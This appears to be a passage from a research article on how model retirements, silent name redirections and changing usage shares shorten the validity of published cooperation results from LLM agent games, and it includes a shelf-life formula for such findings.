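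Removal dates can also change or conflict, so it helps to compare several lists when compiling them. In June 2026 Google gave October 16 as the earliest shutdown date for its main Gemini 2.5 models, but in September it said it would keep serving them "until further notice". In August OpenAI listed the GPT-4 snapshot gpt-4-1106-preview both as shut down on March 26 and as due for shutdown on October 23. OpenAI now gives shutdown dates for some models in the list that programs can request, so researchers can save those dates with their results on the day of the experiment.

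### Studies that lose all their models

When a study compares several models, their developers may retire them at different times. Mori and Johnson's bar experiments, published in 2026, used six models. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its interface in April and will remove Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. OpenAI set October 23 as the last day for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Google still runs Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but since September 18 it has limited access to people who were already using them. From December 2026, a team that has never used Gemini 2.5 will be unable to get any of the six models from their developers.

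Borah's study of unequal power, also from 2026, used five OpenAI models and one open-weight model. OpenAI's interface will offer none of the five after January 14, 2027. Six of the eight OpenAI models in Affonso's comparison, including GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, will also be unavailable by that date.

GPT-5 Mini will leave use 34 days before the older GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI recommends gpt-6-luna as the replacement for GPT-4o Mini and gpt-6.1-terra for GPT-5 Mini. A customer who keeps GPT-4o Mini until it leaves use and then follows this advice will never use GPT-5 Mini. The 44-point fall in cooperation measured between the two Mini models therefore does not measure the effect of that customer's switch to gpt-6-luna.

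### Old names that lead to new models

Some models are retired without causing an error for people who still request them. When Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on March 9, 2026, it redirected the old name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In Affonso's comparison, the newer model cooperated about 20 points less often. Affonso reached both models through Google's cloud service, where the redirection may not apply. If the difference also holds on the interface where it does apply, anyone who kept using the old name was switched to a less cooperative model.

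Google did the same on October 8, 2026, with two generally available Flash models. It had released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, with an introductory price until the end of December, and eight weeks later it began sending every request for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May, now go to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A researcher who ran a fishery game on Gemini 3.7 Flash in September and repeated it in November would have tested two different models, even though the name included a version number, unlike an obvious alias such as gemini-flash-latest.

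This redirection is worse for research than a shutdown, because a researcher whose request fails at least learns that the model is gone. Google announced the redirection in its release notes, but an operator whose program is still running has little reason to read them.

### Removal from chat products

Many people use models through a finished product such as ChatGPT, where models are removed on a separate schedule. The table compares the removal dates for five OpenAI models.

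| Model | Leaves ChatGPT | Leaves the programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | June 27, 2026 | July 14, 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 | February 13, 2026 | January 14, 2027 |
| o4-mini | February 13, 2026 | October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | March 11, 2026 | April 1, 2027 |
| o3 | August 26, 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

GPT-5.1 was in ChatGPT for about four months, but developers will have been able to call it for more than 16 months. When OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT, it confirmed that the model would remain available through the API. By contrast, developers lost access to GPT-4.5 in July 2025, while paying ChatGPT users could select it until June 2026, as The Decoder reported. For almost a year, people were using a model that researchers could no longer test automatically.

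Customers can lose a model at different times, even within ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, but made no change to the API at that time. Business, enterprise and education customers kept the model until April 3 in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular tasks.

OpenAI has only partly removed GPT-5.5, so whether it is still in use depends on the product and the menu option selected. ShaggyBeats, a user of OpenAI's developer forum, complained in *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?* that the "Medium" reasoning option had moved to a newer model without warning. According to a reply citing OpenAI's Help Center, GPT-5.6 Sol now powered the Medium, High and Extra High options on eligible plans, while GPT-5.5 Instant was still the default for quick answers. As of mid-November 2026, OpenAI had announced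 no date for removing GPT-5.5 from the API, except for a preview version for cybersecurity.

On August 31, 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini from Codex, its coding agent, for users who sign in with a ChatGPT account, according to its release notes. Users who sign in with an API key kept both models. Two copies of the same agent program could therefore end up on different models if their owners signed in differently. OpenAI told customers to update custom agents and scheduled tasks that relied on either model.

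### Other hosts and preserved weights

Cloud hosts can keep a model longer than its developer does, as Google Cloud did with Claude 3 Haiku, or remove it sooner. In May 2026 Microsoft planned to offer GPT-4.1 to US government customers until October 14, 2027, nine months after OpenAI's shutdown date. Under the same plan, Microsoft would retire GPT-4o's November 2024 snapshot on October 1, 2026, more than three months before OpenAI's date.

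Microsoft named GPT-4.1 as the replacement for GPT-4o, but OpenAI recommends gpt-6-luna as the replacement for both models. Researchers who want to test the successor to GPT-4o would therefore have to test at least GPT-4.1 and gpt-6-luna, and OpenAI is already phasing out GPT-4.1.

After a developer removes a model, outsiders depend on what the developer chooses to keep. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, but this does not yet let anyone outside the company run them. OpenAI makes no such commitment in its retirement list, but some developers can arrange with its sales team to rent dedicated capacity after the shutdown date. Google describes a shut-down model as completely turned off.

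A research group with enough money might use OpenAI's offer to finish a comparison. The offer could also let a large company run an old agent for years after the model has left the public lists, so a removal date does not always mark the end of a model's use.

### What is known about actual use

Developers rarely publish how many people use each model, but OpenAI defended its removal of GPT-4o by stating that only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still used it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people, based on 100 million daily users. GPT-4o's use in ChatGPT had therefore almost ended about a year before its last snapshots were due to leave the API.

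The figure also gives a rough idea of how quickly use can fall. If nearly all ChatGPT users were using GPT-4o until GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, and GPT-4o's share then fell steadily to 0.1 per cent by the end of January 2026, the share halved about every two and a half weeks. The real decline was probably more abrupt, because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after some paying subscribers objected.

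A change of default can move many users to a different model at once. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that free users would get GPT-5.6 Luna as their default model. The same update changed GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users, to make its answers more factually reliable and more focused. The model kept its name, so even complete records of which model names people use would not have shown this change.

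Businesses that build agents on the programming interface probably switch models more slowly than ChatGPT users, since somebody has to test and approve the new model. OpenAI described several models that it scheduled for retirement in September 2025 as having "declining usage", which suggests that many customers switch before they have to. It gave no numbers, so we can't tell whether half of them switch in three months or in a year.

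Resellers such as OpenRouter can provide data on usage shares, but only for the requests that pass through them. Their counts leave out requests that companies send directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, conversations in ChatGPT, and the use of open-weight models on private machines. Their customers may also switch models faster than average, because they chose a service that makes switching easy.

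Token counts are also a poor measure of how many decisions a model makes. An agent that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each choice produces 200 times as many tokens per decision as one that answers in ten. How long a finding stays valid depends on each model's share of decisions in situations like the game. A model could lead a token ranking because programmers use it to write code, and still be rare among agents that negotiate or share a resource.

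Companies have much better information about their own agents. Anthropic, for example, lets customers export their usage for each model. A company that runs 70 per cent of its negotiating agents on one model and 30 per cent on another could run the game with that mix to calculate its own *θ(t)*, the result the game would give with the agents in use at time *t*. The result would be right for that company even if the rest of the industry used a very different mix.

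### The delay before publication

Part of the time a finding stays valid passes before it is published, and the dates of the models often allow only a rough estimate of this delay. Piatti and colleagues tested a GPT-4o snapshot dated May 13, 2024, and published in the same year, so at most seven and a half months passed between their last experiments and publication. The El Farol simulation with 20 agents used a snapshot dated August 6, 2024, and the paper appeared in 2025. The model was therefore at least about five months old at publication, although the experiments may have been more recent.

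Choosing an old model can add much more delay than writing and review. When Mori and Johnson published in 2026, Claude 3 Haiku, which they tested, was at least 21 months old and had at most a few months left on Anthropic's interface. Affonso tested both GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper cannot have been complete before Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on February 19, 2026, when GPT-4o Mini was already 19 months old.

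Old models are worth testing because they are often cheap and link new results to earlier ones. Without them, Affonso could not have shown how cooperation changed across versions. But a single rate from an old model should not count as a description of current agents just because the paper reporting it is new.

### A shelf-life calculation

Affonso's figures for OpenAI's Mini models can show how quickly replacement makes a finding wrong. Suppose that on the day of the experiment every relevant agent runs on GPT-4o Mini, with a cooperation rate of 50.3 per cent, and that agents then switch one by one to GPT-5 Mini, with a rate of 6.3 per cent. If a share *s* has switched, the error in the published rate is

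44 × *s* percentage points

A reader who accepts an error of ten points can rely on the old figure until *s*, the share of agents that have switched, reaches 10 / 44, or about 23 per cent. If half of the remaining agents switch every six months, *s* after *t* months is 1 − 2^(−*t*/6), which reaches that level after about 2.2 months.

More generally, let *D* be the difference between the two models' rates, *ε* the tolerance and *h* the time in which half of the remaining agents switch. The shelf life is then

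*t* = −*h* × log₂(1 − *ε* / *D*)

If *D* is no larger than *ε*, the finding never expires because of this replacement. The next table shows the formula's results with a tolerance of ten points.

| Difference between the models | Half switch in 3 months | Half switch in 6 months | Half switch in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 points (GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini) | 1.1 months | 2.2 months | 4.5 months |
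| 20 points (the median step in Affonso's data) | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 2 points (Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6) | no expiry | no expiry | no expiry |

The switching speeds are assumptions, since no public data establish them for agents. For the median step, the shelf life is the time it takes half the agents to switch, because half of a 20-point difference is ten points. Shelf life depends strongly on both switching speed and step size, so it can't be calculated only from how often developers release new models.

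The 2.2-month result also assumes that no agents had switched models when the experiment took place. GPT-5 Mini dates from August 2025, more than six months before Affonso's paper could have been finished. If agents had been switching at the assumed six-month rate since then, about 52 per cent would have switched by February 19, 2026, and the error in GPT-4o Mini's rate would already have been 23 points. The error would therefore have exceeded a ten-point tolerance before the paper was published.

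Other assumptions could change the answer in either direction. The calculation treats the published rates as exact and leaves out agents from other developers. It also uses one prompt for all agents, although changing the prompt can shift a cooperation rate more than changing the model. Customers may also switch to a model other than GPT-5 Mini. If GPT-4o Mini's users all wait for gpt-6-luna, and that model cooperates in 45 per cent of rounds, the old rate will still be within ten points of the new one.

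Finally, many agents may switch models at once. When Google redirected Gemini 3.7 Flash, every agent that called it through the Gemini interface changed model on the same day. If a study had measured those agents a week earlier, and the two models had differed by more than the tolerance, the study's shelf life would have been one week, however slowly customers usually switch.

### Groups of old and new agents

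Multiplying 44 points by the share of new agents is correct only if each agent behaves the same whoever it meets. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an older agent that retaliates will cooperate less once some of its partners run on a less cooperative model. Let *M* be the average cooperation rate in a pair that contains one old and one new agent. If agents meet at random, and if pairs of the same model cooperate at the published rates, the overall rate is

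(1 − *s*)² × 50.3 + 2*s*(1 − *s*) × *M* + *s*² × 6.3

Simple averaging works if *M* is 28.3, halfway between the two rates. Suppose instead that retaliation lowers *M* to 15, a value invented here because Affonso did not publish a rate for this pairing. The ten-point tolerance is then reached when 15 per cent of agents have switched, which takes 1.4 months instead of 2.2.

The difference is larger in the fishery, where one agent can ruin the result for all five. Suppose that a study finds a survival rate of 100 per cent, that agents gradually switch to a model whose groups always fail, and that one such agent is enough to empty the lake. A group then survives only if all five members still run on the old model, which happens with probability (1 − *s*)⁵. In the reverse case, the survival rate starts at 0 and agents switch to a successful model, but every group still fails until its last weak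 member has switched. The table again uses a ten-point tolerance and a six-month switching time.

| Method | Share of agents that must switch | Shelf life |
|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging, in either direction | 10% | 4 weeks |
| Successful groups gain weak members | 2% | 6 days |
| Failing groups gain strong members | 63% | 8.6 months |

Under these assumptions, a finding that agents can keep the fish alive stops being true within a week, but a finding that they cannot may stay true for most of a year, even as more than half of the agents become good at the game. An average of the models' separate scores would not show either pattern.

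One weak member does not always make a real group collapse. In the GovSim rerun, a single GPT-4o-mini agent was enough to make GPT-4-turbo's groups collapse, but DeepSeek-V3's groups survived with one. If successful groups can survive one weak member but not two, the finding lasts about a month, close to the simple average. If a company runs all five agents on one model and switches them together, no group is mixed and the simple average is right.

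### Evidence from closer to deployment

Shopping agents are closer to commercial use than simulated fishers. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had models choose products in a mock online shop and found that the choices differed sharply between models. Demand could therefore shift from one product to another when customers' agents switch models, even if prices and descriptions stay the same. Because the shop was simulated, the study is better evidence that models differ than that any particular product will gain or lose sales.

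No published study appears to have later checked a dated result from an agent game against the agents people were using by then. The GovSim reruns came closest, but the researchers chose the models themselves and did not weight them by use. A proper check would need usage records and system prompts from companies that run such agents, and these are usually confidential. Estimates of how long findings stay valid are therefore based on measured differences between models and guesses about how fast people switch models.

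### Reasons a finding may last longer

Findings about a model can stay relevant for some users if the model is withdrawn slowly. GPT-4.1 has a planned life of 30 months on Microsoft's government service, and Google limited access to Gemini 2.5 partly to preserve capacity for customers' existing systems. An organisation that runs agents on one of these models can still use results about it, even if they are years out of date for most people, provided that its prompts and other settings are similar to those tested.

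Replacing a model also matters less when its successor behaves similarly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 had almost the same average cooperation rate, so a customer who moved from one to the other could have kept using the old figure. But Anthropic recommends Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement for Sonnet 4.5, and Affonso did not test Sonnet 5.5, so the old figure may not hold after Sonnet 4.5 retires. Patterns that Affonso found in nearly all models, such as cooperating more with opponents that cooperate, are more likely to hold for the new model.

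Customers' own tests could preserve some behaviour too. OpenAI advises customers to compare both models' outputs on typical requests before switching, and Anthropic also recommends thorough testing. A company that finds its new agent paying too much for supplies may change the prompt or choose another model. But these tests preserve only the behaviour the company measures. A company that checks speed, cost and correct answers might not notice that its new model cooperates 44 points less often, especially if its agents seldom interact with agents outside the company.
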